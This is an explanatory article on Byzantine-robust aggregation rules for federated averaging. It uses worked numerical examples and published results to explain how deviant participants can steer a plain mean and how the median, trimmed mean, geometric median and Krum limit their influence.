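# Byzantine-robust aggregation in federated averaging: what it guarantees against deviant participants

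## Federated averaging and why one participant can steer a mean

Federated averaging trains one machine-learning model on data that stays in many separate places. Each participant, such as a phone, a hospital or a data centre, trains a copy of the model on its own data. A central server averages the results into one shared model and sends it out again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues proposed the method for mobile phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), because people's photos and typed messages are private and often too bulky to collect.

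Because this procedure averages the participants' results, one participant that sends a bad enough result can move the shared model anywhere. Byzantine-robust aggregation methods replace the average with something harder to move, such as a median, so that a minority of bad participants has only a limited effect.

### One round

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which together form a vector w. Training changes w in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures the model's errors on some data. The gradient of the loss points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, so each step goes the opposite way.

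One round of federated averaging runs as follows.

1. The server sends the current shared parameters w to the participants.
2. Participant i starts from w, trains on its own mᵢ records, usually for many gradient steps, and ends with parameters wᵢ.
3. It sends back its update, the difference Δᵢ = wᵢ − w.
4. The server takes a weighted average of the updates and adds it to w. The result is the new shared model, and the next round starts from there.

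The function that the server applies to the updates in step 4 is the aggregation rule. In federated averaging, each participant's weight is its share of the data:

pᵢ = mᵢ / (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

new w = w + p₁Δ₁ + p₂Δ₂ + … + pₙΔₙ

If three hospitals hold 600, 300 and 100 records, their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Malkani (2026) writes the rule this way in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, a study of hospital collaborations. McMahan and colleagues average the parameters wᵢ instead of the differences, which is equivalent because the shares add up to 1. Their server also picks a random subset of the phones each round, so the shares have to be computed over that subset to add up to 1. With equal shares, the rule is the plain mean of the updates, and much of the theory assumes that case.

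If every participant took a single gradient step on all of its data, the round would be ordinary gradient descent on the pooled data. Taking many steps per round saves communication because training needs fewer rounds. When McMahan and colleagues trained a next-word predictor on 10 million social-media posts from more than 500,000 authors, federated averaging reached 10.5% accuracy in 35 rounds, while the one-step version needed 820.

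Whether averaging the parameters of neural networks works can depend on where the networks started. McMahan and colleagues trained two small digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. When the two started from different random parameters, averaging them produced a bad network. When they started from the same parameters, the average had a lower loss than either network. Federated averaging starts every copy from the same w each round, so averaging should work as long as the copies do not move too far apart before the next merge. This movement away from the shared model is called drift. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) discusses drift in DiLoCo, which adapts federated averaging to language models trained across separate clusters of computers. In DiLoCo, more local steps per round worsen performance because the copies diverge further before the server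 merges them.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 72 billion parameters, trained in rounds of this kind on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments) over ordinary internet links. Participants took 30 local steps per round, and the run averaged their compressed updates with equal weights. Anyone with the hardware could join or leave, and there was no list of approved members.

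### Faults, attacks and drifted copies

McMahan and colleagues mention participants that send corrupted updates but leave the problem out of scope. The usual treatment borrows from research on reliable computer systems. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger. Some of them are traitors who "may do anything they wish". The loyal generals must all adopt the same plan, and a small number of traitors must not be able to make them adopt a bad one.

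Agreement is hard because a traitor can tell different generals different things. With ordinary spoken messages, it is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. Federated averaging avoids this part of the problem because every participant sends one vector to one server, and if the server is trustworthy, everyone gets the same model back. Deviant participants can still make that model a bad one, just as traitors can lead loyal generals to adopt a bad plan. For a choice between attack and retreat, Lamport and colleagues suggest a majority vote, which a few traitors can change only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither choice is clearly bad. There is no such simple vote for vectors with billions of coordinates, and much of the research on robust aggregation is a search for a substitute.

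A Byzantine participant, or deviant participant, is one that may send any vector at all. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, set out a threat model, meaning a list of what the defender assumes about the attacker, that later work largely follows:

- The server is reliable. Up to f of the n participants are deviant, and the server does not know which ones.
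- The deviant participants know the aggregation rule and every honest update, and they can coordinate. If one of them sends nothing, the server treats its update as zero.
- The honest participants draw their data independently from the same source, so their updates are independent estimates that scatter around one common value, the true gradient.

Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, assume an even stronger attacker. Their deviant participants also know all the data and the random numbers that the server will use, and a different set of participants may be deviant in each round. They assume that the server knows the bound f, arguing that its operator can estimate it from past failures. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, still use this framework and judge an aggregation rule by its worst case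 over all possible sets of n − f honest participants.

The assumption that deviant participants can read the others' updates is deliberately pessimistic, since a miscalibrated scanner in one hospital can't do that. But a guarantee that holds against every vector f participants could send holds whatever the reason for sending it. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, the conference version of the same work, list software bugs, network delays and biases in local data alongside attackers. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, add crashes and faulty hardware. Malkani adds mistakes in how a hospital maps its diagnostic labels. A copy that has drifted far from the rest also counts as one of the f participants, even without a bug or bad intent, because it sends an unusual vector.

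The assumption about the honest participants matters just as much, because a bound on f is of little use unless their updates cluster around a useful value. Both 2017 threat models also treat an update as a gradient computed at the shared model, but a participant that takes 30 local steps sends the combined result of gradients computed at successive local models.

### Seven updates

A small example makes the problem concrete. Suppose a model has only two parameters, and n = 7 participants with equal data shares train it. Five are honest and send

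(1.0, 1.0), (1.2, 0.8), (0.8, 1.2), (1.1, 1.1) and (0.9, 0.9).

The other f = 2 are deviant and both send (10, −10).

The honest updates average to exactly (1, 1), and none of them lies further than about 0.28 from that point. The mean of all seven is

((5 + 20) / 7, (5 − 20) / 7) ≈ (3.57, −2.14).

The server's average is about 4.06 away from the honest mean, roughly fourteen times as far as the most distant honest update. All five honest participants would raise the second parameter, but the server lowers it by more than twice as much.

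These two deviants each send a fixed vector, without controlling the exact average that results. A participant that knows the other updates can steer the average much more effectively, even alone.

### Any fixed weighting has the same flaw

Blanchard and colleagues prove this for every rule that multiplies the updates by fixed non-zero weights λ₁, …, λₙ and adds them up. Let U be any vector whatever. Participant n sends

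Δₙ = (U − λ₁Δ₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Δₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

Put this into the sum λ₁Δ₁ + … + λₙΔₙ and everything cancels except U. That is the whole proof.

In the example, suppose one deviant still sends (10, −10) and the second wants to stop training altogether. The other six updates add up to (15, −5), so the second deviant sends (−15, 5), which makes the mean (0, 0). If it instead wanted the server's output to be exactly (10, −10), it would send (55, −65).

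Weighting updates by data share does not protect the mean, because those weights are also fixed. A participant with a small share can compensate by sending a larger false update. With 1% of the data, it has to send roughly a hundred times the shift it wants, and the rule does not limit the length of an update. For some otherwise robust rules, data-share weights make matters worse because they can give control to one large participant, such as the centre that holds 53.4% of the training images in one of Malkani's datasets. Setting the deviant's weight to zero would work, as Blanchard and colleagues remark, if the server knew which participant it was. Averaging a random subset does not help either, because Chen and colleagues' attacker knows in advance which subset the server will draw.

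An attacker needs to know everyone else's updates only if it wants to move the mean to an exact target. Real attackers often can't see those updates before sending their own, but they can still wreck the model by sending an enormous vector.

The proof depends on the weights being fixed. Lidin and colleagues rescale each update relative to the median length before averaging, so that no participant can dominate the mean by sending a very large update. They also have a validator that tests some of the updates on small batches of data and selects which ones enter the average. Rescaling makes a participant's effective weight depend on what it sends, so the cancellation above no longer holds. For the seven updates, reducing the deviants to the median length of about 1.44 would give a mean of roughly (1.0, 0.4). This is far better than (3.57, −2.14), but the second coordinate is still less than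 half of what it should be, because an update of ordinary length can point in the wrong direction.

### The breakdown point

Statisticians faced the same problem with outliers long before federated learning. Their standard measure of it is a rule's breakdown point, the smallest fraction of its inputs that must be replaced to push its output arbitrarily far. *Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) defines this for a finite sample of n values as k/n, where k is the smallest number of replaced values that can have this effect.

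For the mean, k = 1. Moving one update by a distance M moves the mean by M/n, and M has no limit. The breakdown point is therefore 1/n, which is 1/7 in the example. It falls, and so gets worse, as more participants join, even though each one's weight shrinks.

The highest possible breakdown point is about one half for any rule that meets a mild condition called translation equivariance, which means that if every participant adds the same vector c to its update, the output also moves by c. Oja (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, gives a short argument for an even number of values, and it carries over to seven participants split into a group of four and a group of three. In one scenario, the four are deviant and add c to their original updates. In another, the three are deviant and subtract c from theirs. Adding c to all seven updates in the second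 scenario gives the updates in the first, so the two outputs differ by exactly c. As c grows, at least one of the outputs must therefore grow without bound, even though neither scenario changes more than four of the seven updates.

In general, the cap is (n + 1)/2, rounded down to a whole number and then divided by n. It is exactly one half when n is even. When n = 7 it is 4/7, which exceeds one half only because four is the first whole number above 3.5. In both cases, no such rule can be guaranteed to withstand deviation by half of its participants. According to Rousseeuw (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, this cap has been known since work by the statistician David Donoho in 1982, and some rules reach it.

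The claim is false without the equivariance condition. A rule that always outputs zero never breaks down, and Yin and colleagues use it as an example of a rule that no deviant can affect but that learns nothing. A more realistic example is a server that takes the plain mean and caps its size at a fixed maximum. Its output cannot go to infinity, so its breakdown point is 1 by the usual definition, but a single participant can still choose any output within the permitted range. Oja discusses a stricter definition under which this kind of capped estimator breaks down with one outlier.

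Bareilles and colleagues reach nearly the same bound without the equivariance condition. They measure how far a rule's output can lie from the honest average, relative to the spread of the honest updates, which rules out the constant rule. By that measure, a rule can be robust only if n > 2f. For example, with n = 4 and f = 2, two participants might send (1, 1) and the other two (10, −10), and either pair could be the honest one.

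Seven participants with two deviants easily satisfy n > 2f (7 > 4). The plain mean still fails, while rules such as the median and Krum keep the result close to (1, 1).

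## Median, trimmed mean and geometric median

If the largest of seven numbers grows from 10 to 10 million, their median doesn't change. But an update is a vector, and a set of vectors has no obvious middle. One solution is to take the median of each coordinate separately. Another is to find the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

### One coordinate at a time

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the n values that the participants sent for each parameter and takes the middle one, or the average of the two middle ones if n is even. It then combines the medians into one vector.

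The coordinate-wise trimmed mean has one parameter, a fraction β below one half. In each coordinate, the server discards the βn largest and βn smallest values and averages the remaining (1 − 2β)n. Setting β = 0 gives the plain mean, and trimming as much as possible gives the median.

In the running example, the sorted values are

first parameter: 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, **1.1**, 1.2, 10, 10

second parameter: −10, −10, 0.8, **0.9**, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2

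The median takes the fourth value in each list, which gives (1.1, 0.9). A trimmed mean with β = 2/7 drops two values from each end. It averages 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 in the first list and 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 in the second, so it also gives (1.1, 0.9). Both results are about 0.14 from the honest mean of (1, 1), while the plain mean was 4.06 away.

The deviants still cause a small bias, because their values fall together at one end of a list and shift its middle by one place. If they sent (1,000,000, −1,000,000), both results would stay the same, and no other pair of vectors would move either coordinate by more than 0.1. Likewise, once a drifted copy lies beyond the honest values, drifting further gives it no extra influence on these rules.

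The median of each coordinate lies within the range of the honest values whenever deviants are a minority. At least half of the values in a coordinate are greater than or equal to the median, and fewer than half come from deviants, so at least one of those values is honest. The same argument applies on the lower side. For the trimmed mean, suppose there are at most f deviants and the server removes f values from each end. Any value that survives, together with the f values removed from the top, makes f + 1 values at least as large as the survivor, so at least one of them is honest. The same holds at the bottom, so a deviant's value can survive trimming only if it lies within the honest range.

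This guarantee applies to each coordinate separately, so the combined vector can be one that no participant sent. In the example, the combined vector (1.1, 0.9) takes its first number from (1.1, 1.1) and its second from (0.9, 0.9). If three honest participants send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the model does not change even though all three sent nonzero updates.

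The trimmed mean also fails if the server trims too little. If it removed only one value from each end in the example, a 10 and a −10 would survive and the result would be (2.84, −1.24), not much better than the plain mean. The median has no such setting, but it also fails once deviants make up half of the participants. Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, trained a model with four participants on simulated engine data. With that number and β = 1/4, the median and trimmed mean are identical, since both average the two middle values. When two of the four participants were deviant, both rules failed as badly as the plain mean. If two deviant values are at the same end of a sorted list of four, one of them is always in the middle pair and so enters the average.

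### How much accuracy the deviants cost

Yin and colleagues worked out how far a model trained with these rules ends up from the best possible parameters. Their notation differs from that used so far. In their formulas, m is the number of machines (participants), **n is the number of data points on each machine**, and α is the fraction of machines that are deviant.

They consider rounds with a single gradient step, in which every honest machine uses all of its data and the server merges the gradients with the median or the trimmed mean. All the data come from the same source, and the loss is strongly convex, which means that it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point and at least some curvature everywhere. The final error is then of the order

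trimmed mean: α/√n + 1/√(nm)

median: α/√n + 1/√(nm) + 1/n

These expressions leave out constants, logarithms and the number of parameters.

The term α/√n is the error that deviants can add. An honest machine's gradient is an average over n data points, so it typically differs from the true gradient by an amount proportional to 1/√n. Deviants can send gradients that stay within this normal variation without standing out, and the error they cause this way is proportional to their share α. Adding more machines doesn't reduce this term if the same fraction of them is deviant, but giving each machine more data does.

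The term 1/√(nm) is the ordinary error of learning from nm data points in total, which is there even if everyone is honest.

The extra 1/n arises because the server needs the mean gradient, and the median of a skewed distribution differs slightly from the mean even without deviants. Averaging over many data points makes the distribution of each machine's gradient more symmetric, so this gap shrinks quickly as n grows. The gap is no larger than the ordinary error once each machine holds at least as many data points as there are machines.

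Suppose there are a million data points and 10% of the machines are deviant. With 100 machines holding 10,000 points each, the three terms are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.0001, so the median's extra term hardly matters. With 10,000 phones holding 100 points each, the terms are 0.01, 0.001 and 0.01. The deviant participants add ten times as much error as before, and the median's total is nearly twice the trimmed mean's.

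### Why no rule can avoid the first two terms

Yin and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has a worst-case error of at least order α/√n + 1/√(nm), however much the machines communicate. The proof of the α/√n term uses two scenarios that the server can't tell apart. The 1/√(nm) term follows from a standard result about estimating from a finite sample.

Suppose each machine has n samples from a normal distribution, and the goal is to estimate the mean. Consider two possible values of the mean that differ by an amount proportional to α/√n. The distribution of a machine's n samples is nearly the same under either value, with a total variation distance of about α.

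Deviant participants can hide a small difference between two possible distributions of honest data, A and B. If the honest data follows A, they send the kind of data that is more common under B, and if it follows B, they do the reverse. With the right choice, the mixture of honest and deviant data is exactly the same in both cases. The server must then give the same answers in both, and in at least one case it will be wrong by at least half the distance between the two correct answers.

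### What the proofs assume about honest gradients

For the median, Yin and colleagues assume that the gradients have bounded variance and bounded skewness, which limits how lopsided or heavy-tailed each coordinate can be. For the trimmed mean, they make the stronger assumption that the gradients have sub-exponential tails, which means that very large values become exponentially rare.

The reason is that a deviant value can survive trimming anywhere within the honest range, so one extreme honest value gives the deviants more room. Let t be the error of the honest average in one coordinate, and s the distance of the furthest honest value from the truth. The proof shows that the trimmed mean's error is at most

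(t + 3βs) / (1 − 2β).

The 3βs term covers the honest values the server may have discarded by mistake (at most 2β of the total) and the deviant values it may have kept (at most β). In the running example, if (1, 1) is the truth, then t = 0 and s = 0.2, so the limit is 0.4 per coordinate. The actual error was 0.1. The median depends on the honest values near the middle, so a single extreme honest value matters much less.

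The formula holds only if β is at least α, so the server's operator needs an upper bound on the fraction of deviants before choosing β. The bound should not be much higher than necessary, because the guaranteed error grows with β rather than with the true α. An operator who uses the median does not need to know α, but the deviants must still be a minority.

The median's proof also has a less obvious condition: the square root of the ratio of parameters to honest machines must, roughly, stay below one half. That requires more than four honest machines per parameter, and a logarithmic factor raises the number further, so no federation that trains a large neural network comes close to meeting the condition.

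Neural networks also don't have bowl-shaped losses. For a smooth loss of any shape, the theorems guarantee only that training passes through a point where the true gradient is small. That point may be a saddle, where the loss still falls in some directions. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) shows that deviants can make training settle near a saddle as if it were a minimum, even when the server uses a robust rule. The paper's remedy is to push the parameters in random directions whenever the merged gradient becomes small, and check whether training then moves away.

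### A test with flipped labels

Yin and colleagues tested both rules on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They split the 60,000 training images randomly among the machines. On the deviant machines, they replaced every label y with 9 − y, so a 0 became a 9. These machines then computed gradients normally, so their updates were wrong but not unusually large, which makes them harder to spot than the (10, −10) of the running example.

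The first test trained a logistic regression model, which has no hidden layers, on 40 machines, two of them deviant. The second trained a small convolutional neural network on ten machines, one of them deviant. In both tests, the trimmed mean's β equaled the true fraction of deviant machines. The table gives the accuracy on test images.

| Model | Mean, no deviants | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
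|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 5% deviant | 88.0% | 76.8% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| Neural network, 10% deviant | 94.3% | 77.3% | 87.4% | 90.7% |

With logistic regression, two bad machines out of 40 lowered accuracy by 11 points under the plain mean, and both robust rules recovered nearly all of that. The robust rules did less well with the neural network, where the trimmed mean still lost 3.6 points and the median lost 6.9.

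The median's worse result there is more likely due to noise than to the 1/n term, which should be tiny because each machine had 6,000 images. Each machine computed its gradient from only a tenth of its images at every step. The median of ten values uses only the middle two, while the trimmed mean averages eight and so cancels more of the noise. The error rates leave out constant factors of this kind, which can matter a lot when there are only ten machines.

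The median worked in this experiment even though logistic regression on these images has almost 8,000 parameters, which makes 40 machines far too few for the median's theorem to apply. But flipped labels are a mild form of deviance. The threat model allows deviant machines to look at the other updates and choose their own to do the most damage, and these machines did neither.

### The price of many parameters

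Deviants can shift every coordinate of the median slightly at once. An error of 0.1 in each coordinate adds up to a distance of 0.14 over two coordinates and 100 over a million. Honest updates also lie further from their own average as the number of parameters grows, so the median may still be no worse than a typical honest update, but better methods exist.

The 2019 paper by Yin and colleagues writes out how the error of the merged gradient depends on the number of parameters, d:

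| Rule | Upper bound on the error |
|---|---|
| Median | α√d/√n + d/√(nm) + √d/n |
| Trimmed mean | αd/√n + d/√(nm) |
| Iterative filtering | √α/√n + √d/√(nm) |

Iterative filtering finds directions in which the updates are spread unusually widely, gives less weight to the updates responsible, and repeats. Its deviant term doesn't grow with d, but it contains √α instead of the smaller α. If 1% of the machines are deviant, the median has the smaller deviant term only for models with fewer than 100 parameters. The proof for iterative filtering requires that at most a quarter of the machines are deviant and that the gradients have even thinner tails than the trimmed mean requires.

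The favourable factor α in the first two rows also depends on the assumptions about skewness and tails. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares the rules under the weaker assumption that the gradients have bounded variance in every direction. The median and the trimmed mean then have a worst-case error proportional to √(αd), while the best estimators achieve √α. For a model with a million parameters, these differ by a factor of 1,000.

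### The geometric median

The geometric median treats each update as a whole. It is the point z that minimises the sum of the distances to all the updates:

‖z − Δ₁‖ + ‖z − Δ₂‖ + … + ‖z − Δₙ‖

The geometric median is the point z that minimises the sum of its distances to the updates. With a single parameter, it is the ordinary median. Chen and colleagues note that minimising the sum of the squared distances would give the mean instead. Each update can be thought of as pulling z towards itself. With squared distances, the pull grows with the distance, so a far-off update pulls hardest, whereas with plain distances every update pulls with the same strength wherever it is.

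The geometric median z has a breakdown point of about one half, the highest that any translation-equivariant rule can have. If deviant participants dragged z very far from the honest updates, those updates would all pull it back in almost the same direction. As long as honest participants are a majority, their combined pull is stronger, so z can't stay there.

For the seven updates, the geometric median is about (1.05, 0.94), which matches none of them. It lies 0.08 from the honest mean, a little over half the coordinate-wise median's distance. This advantage depends on what the deviants send. If both deviants had sent (10, 10), the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean would all have been (1.1, 1.1).

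Chen and colleagues use a bound that holds for any attack. If a fraction α of the updates is deviant and all the others lie within a distance r of some point, the geometric median lies within

2(1 − α) / (1 − 2α) × r

of that point. The factor is 2.25 when 10% are deviant, 6 when 40% are and 51 when 49% are. So the guarantee becomes almost useless well before the breakdown point, even though the error stays finite.

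Another weakness of this bound is that the distance r, which describes how far individual honest updates scatter, doesn't shrink when more participants join. The plain mean of honest updates does become more accurate. To recover some of that accuracy, Chen and colleagues divide the machines into groups, average the gradients within each group and take the geometric median of the group averages. One deviant can corrupt its group's average, so there must be more than twice as many groups as deviants. With 100 machines and five deviants, for example, 20 groups of five would leave at least 15 groups without a deviant.

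This method's error is of order √α/√n + 1/√(nm), again leaving out the number of parameters. The first term is larger than the α/√n that Yin and colleagues later proved for the trimmed mean, by a factor of ten when 1% of participants are deviant.

### Finding it by repeated averaging

Weiszfeld's algorithm approximates the geometric median, which has no simple formula, by repeated averaging. The server starts with a guess z, weights each update by 1 divided by its distance from z, and uses the weighted average as the next guess. When the guess stops moving, the pulls described above balance.

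The first guess is the plain mean of the seven updates, (3.57, −2.14), and the next three are (2.24, −0.52), (1.55, 0.33) and (1.25, 0.70). Each step moves the guess closer to the honest updates, which gain weight while the deviant updates lose it.

Because each step is a weighted average, the method can work even when the server is not allowed to see individual updates. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) uses this property in a version of federated averaging called robust federated aggregation (RFA). RFA is meant for systems with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the weighted average of the participants' updates. Sorting the values in each coordinate would be hard under such a protocol. In RFA, the server sends out its current guess, each participant computes its own weight from the distance between its update and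 the guess, and the protocol returns the new average. A small minimum distance prevents division by zero.

Pillutla and colleagues use three such passes per round, so each round requires three times as much communication as ordinary federated averaging. Each participant's starting weight is its share of the data, so RFA tolerates corruption of up to half of the total data weight rather than half of the participants.

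RFA provably converges for least-squares regression if all participants' data come from the same source and fewer than half of the participants are corrupted. In the experiments, however, participants' data came from different sources. One experiment used handwritten characters from 1,000 writers, and another used lines from 628 roles in Shakespeare's plays, with each writer or role treated as one participant.

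In the harshest test, the corrupted participants chose their parameters so that the plain average became the negative of what it should have been. Ordinary federated averaging diverged in nearly every case, while RFA still converged. When the corrupted participants trained normally on damaged data, such as photographic negatives or reversed text, RFA improved on the plain average for a linear model. It did about as well as the plain average for the two neural networks, so the extra communication brought little benefit there.

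RFA also does not withstand fully Byzantine participants. Its guarantee allows a corrupted participant to send any parameters, but assumes that it keeps them fixed during the three passes and calculates its weight honestly. The server can't check either condition, because it never sees the individual values. A participant that cheats in the last pass can move the result anywhere, because that pass computes a plain weighted average. Pillutla and colleagues state that no rule built only from secure averages can prevent this.

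## Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan

The median and the trimmed mean build a new vector from the values that participants sent. The server could instead pick one of the updates and use it unchanged. Most updates come from honest participants, so the natural candidate is the update closest to all the others.

### How two colluders defeat the obvious rule

If the server picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, it picks the update nearest the mean, and deviants can move the mean anywhere. This is because, for any vector x, the sum of squared distances to the n updates equals n‖x − mean‖² plus an amount that doesn't depend on x.

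In the running example, if one deviant sends (10, −10) and the other sends (55, −65), the mean is again (10, −10). The first deviant's update is selected because its distance from the mean is zero.

Blanchard and colleagues point out that the rule withstands a single deviant. A lone participant that submits a distant update shifts the mean only a small part of the way toward it, so the mean stays closer to the honest updates. With two deviants, one can pull the mean away from the honest updates while the other submits an update near the shifted mean, and the rule selects that second update.

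The server can also examine every group of n − f updates and average the most compact one, meaning the group whose two furthest members are closest together. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) calls this rule Brute. It needs only n ≥ 2f + 1, but the number of groups grows very quickly. Seven participants with two deviants give 21 groups, while 57 participants with 27 deviants give about 1.4 × 10¹⁶. A server that checked a billion groups per second would need more than five months for a single round.

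### Krum

Krum ignores far-away updates without searching through groups. Blanchard and colleagues named it after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. The server does the following:

1. It computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. It gives each update a score, the sum of the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours.
3. It outputs the update with the lowest score. If several tie, it takes the one from the participant with the smallest identifier.

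With n = 7 and f = 2, each update has three neighbours.

| Update | Squared distances to its three nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 1.0) | 0.02, 0.02, 0.08 | 0.12 |
| (1.1, 1.1) | 0.02, 0.08, 0.10 | 0.20 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 0.02, 0.08, 0.10 | 0.20 |
| (1.2, 0.8) | 0.08, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.28 |
| (0.8, 1.2) | 0.08, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.28 |
| (10, −10), sent twice | 0, 194.08, 201.62 | 395.70 |

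Krum returns (1.0, 1.0), which happens to be the honest mean. Each deviant update has the other as a neighbour at distance zero, but its score also depends on its distances to two more neighbours, both of which are honest updates.

The trick with (55, −65) no longer works either. Every honest update still has three honest neighbours, so their scores stay the same, and (10, −10) now scores about 598.

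The deviants have a better chance of being selected if their updates are close to the honest ones. If both sent (1.3, 0.9), each would score 0.10, the lowest score, and Krum would return their vector. It lies 0.32 from the honest mean, slightly further than any honest update. So Krum can select a deviant's update, but here the resulting error is about as small as the spread among honest updates.

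Most of the computation goes into the pairwise distances. There are n(n − 1)/2 of them, and each covers all d parameters, so the total is on the order of n²d operations, compared with nd for the mean. With 100 participants and a billion parameters, each round requires about five trillion squared differences. The number of operations grows only linearly with d, which matters because d is much larger than n.

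### What Krum guarantees

Blanchard and colleagues define a property called (α, f)-Byzantine resilience. Here α is an angle, not the fraction of deviants as in Yin and colleagues' formulas. Let g be the true gradient and F the rule's output. The rule has the property if, whatever f deviants send,

- the average output E[F] satisfies ⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)‖g‖², with α below 90 degrees, and
- the average size of F, along with its average second, third and fourth powers where the proof needs them, stays within limits that depend only on the honest updates.

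The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point less than 90 degrees apart. The first condition therefore means that a step reduces the loss on average. It holds whenever E[F] is within ‖g‖ sin α of g, because a ball of that radius around g doesn't reach the origin. The plain mean fails this condition, since one deviant can make it output −g every time.

The second condition keeps the output from varying so much that training makes no progress even when its steps are good on average. Under standard assumptions about the loss and the step sizes, training with a rule that meets both conditions reaches a region where the gradient is zero.

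Krum selects the update with the lowest score, so its proof must show that a deviant participant's update can score lowest only if it is close to the honest updates.

B has n − f − 2 neighbours, and at most f − 1 of them are other deviants, so at least n − 2f − 1 are honest (two in the example). If B's score is small, B must be close to those honest neighbours.

B's score is also no larger than the score of any honest update V. Some of V's neighbours may be deviants, but they can choose their distances to V only up to a limit. Of the n − 1 other updates, n − f − 2 are V's neighbours, which leaves f + 1 outside. At most f of these are deviant, so at least one is honest, and no neighbour is farther from V than this honest update is. V's score therefore has a limit that depends only on distances between honest updates, and so does B's. The rule uses n − f − 2 neighbours because with one more,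 all the updates left outside could be deviant.

The theorem requires n ≥ 2f + 3, so with two deviants it covers only seven or more participants. With five, Krum would score each update by its distance to just one neighbour. The two deviants could send the same vector, score zero and be selected however far that vector was from the honest updates. With six, each deviant's score would also include one honest neighbour, but the error formula would divide by n − 2f − 2, which is zero.

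### How quiet the honest updates must be

The theorem also requires the honest updates to be accurate. Let σ be the typical error of an honest update in one coordinate, so that its distance from g is typically √d σ. The condition is

η √d σ < ‖g‖

where

η² = 2 × [n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2)].

The angle then follows from sin α = η √d σ / ‖g‖.

For n = 7 and f = 2, η is about 7.3. If (1, 1) is the true gradient in the running example, then ‖g‖ ≈ 1.41, and the scatter must stay below about 0.19 to meet the condition. The five honest updates have a typical distance of 0.20 from (1, 1), so the example narrowly misses the condition, even though its honest updates look tightly clustered and Krum works well on it.

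The requirement becomes much stricter with more participants. With 100 participants, η is about 21 for ten deviants and about 69 for 33. With 33 deviants, a typical honest error must therefore be at most about 1/69 of the gradient's length.

A participant computes each gradient from a mini-batch of b examples, and averaging over them divides the noise by √b. If the error from a single example were as long as the true gradient, Krum's guarantee would require mini-batches of more than 4,760 examples when 33 of 100 participants are deviant.

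Even then, the condition would not hold throughout training. The gradient shrinks as the model approaches a minimum, but mini-batch noise usually doesn't shrink to zero with it. Once the condition fails, the theorem no longer guarantees that Krum's steps point in a useful direction.

### The first experiments

Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum on the MNIST digits and on Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails for training spam filters. In one set of tests, a third of the participants sent random vectors. Krum did much better than the plain mean under attack, but much worse when nobody attacked.

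The reason is probably noise. Honest participants computed their gradients from only three examples at a time, and Krum used just one of those gradients per round. The plain mean used all of them, so much of the noise cancelled.

The conference reviewers of the paper by Blanchard and colleagues disagreed about how much these results meant. One calculated that 500 rounds with mini-batches of 100 examples use 50,000 examples, less than one pass through the MNIST training set, so the accuracy at round 500 was measured early in training. Another voted against the paper, arguing that nobody would accept such a loss of accuracy unless they were sure that about a third of their machines would misbehave and that a smaller dataset on one machine wouldn't be enough.

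That is a strong objection to using Krum as an everyday rule. The experiments support the claim that Krum survives attacks that ruin the mean, but its drawback applies in every round, even when there is no attack.

### Multi-Krum

Multi-Krum discards less information than Krum by averaging several updates. The server computes the Krum scores as before, then averages the m updates with the lowest scores. Setting m = 1 gives Krum, and m = n gives the plain mean. A common choice is m = n − f, the number of participants the server assumes are honest.

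The 2017 preprint had a slower version, which ran Krum m times and removed the winner after each pass. *Byzantine Tolerant Gradient Descent For Distributed Machine Learning With Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2020), a patent application for the method, uses the simpler form with a single set of scores.

In the running example, Multi-Krum with m = 5 selects the five honest updates and returns their mean, (1, 1). The benefit of averaging is easier to see in the harder case where both deviants send (1.3, 0.9). Krum returns their vector, which is 0.32 from the honest mean. Multi-Krum also selects both deviants, but averages them with three honest updates and returns (1.18, 0.94), which is 0.19 from the honest mean.

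Averaging also reduces the noise in honest updates. With n = 100 participants and f = 10, the mean of 90 independent honest updates has about a ninth of the error of one update. In *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019) express this benefit as training speed. A rule that uses one update can be as slow as 1/n of the speed of averaging, while a rule that uses n − f updates can reach (n − f)/n of that speed. In this example, the two speeds are 1% and 90% of the speed of averaging.

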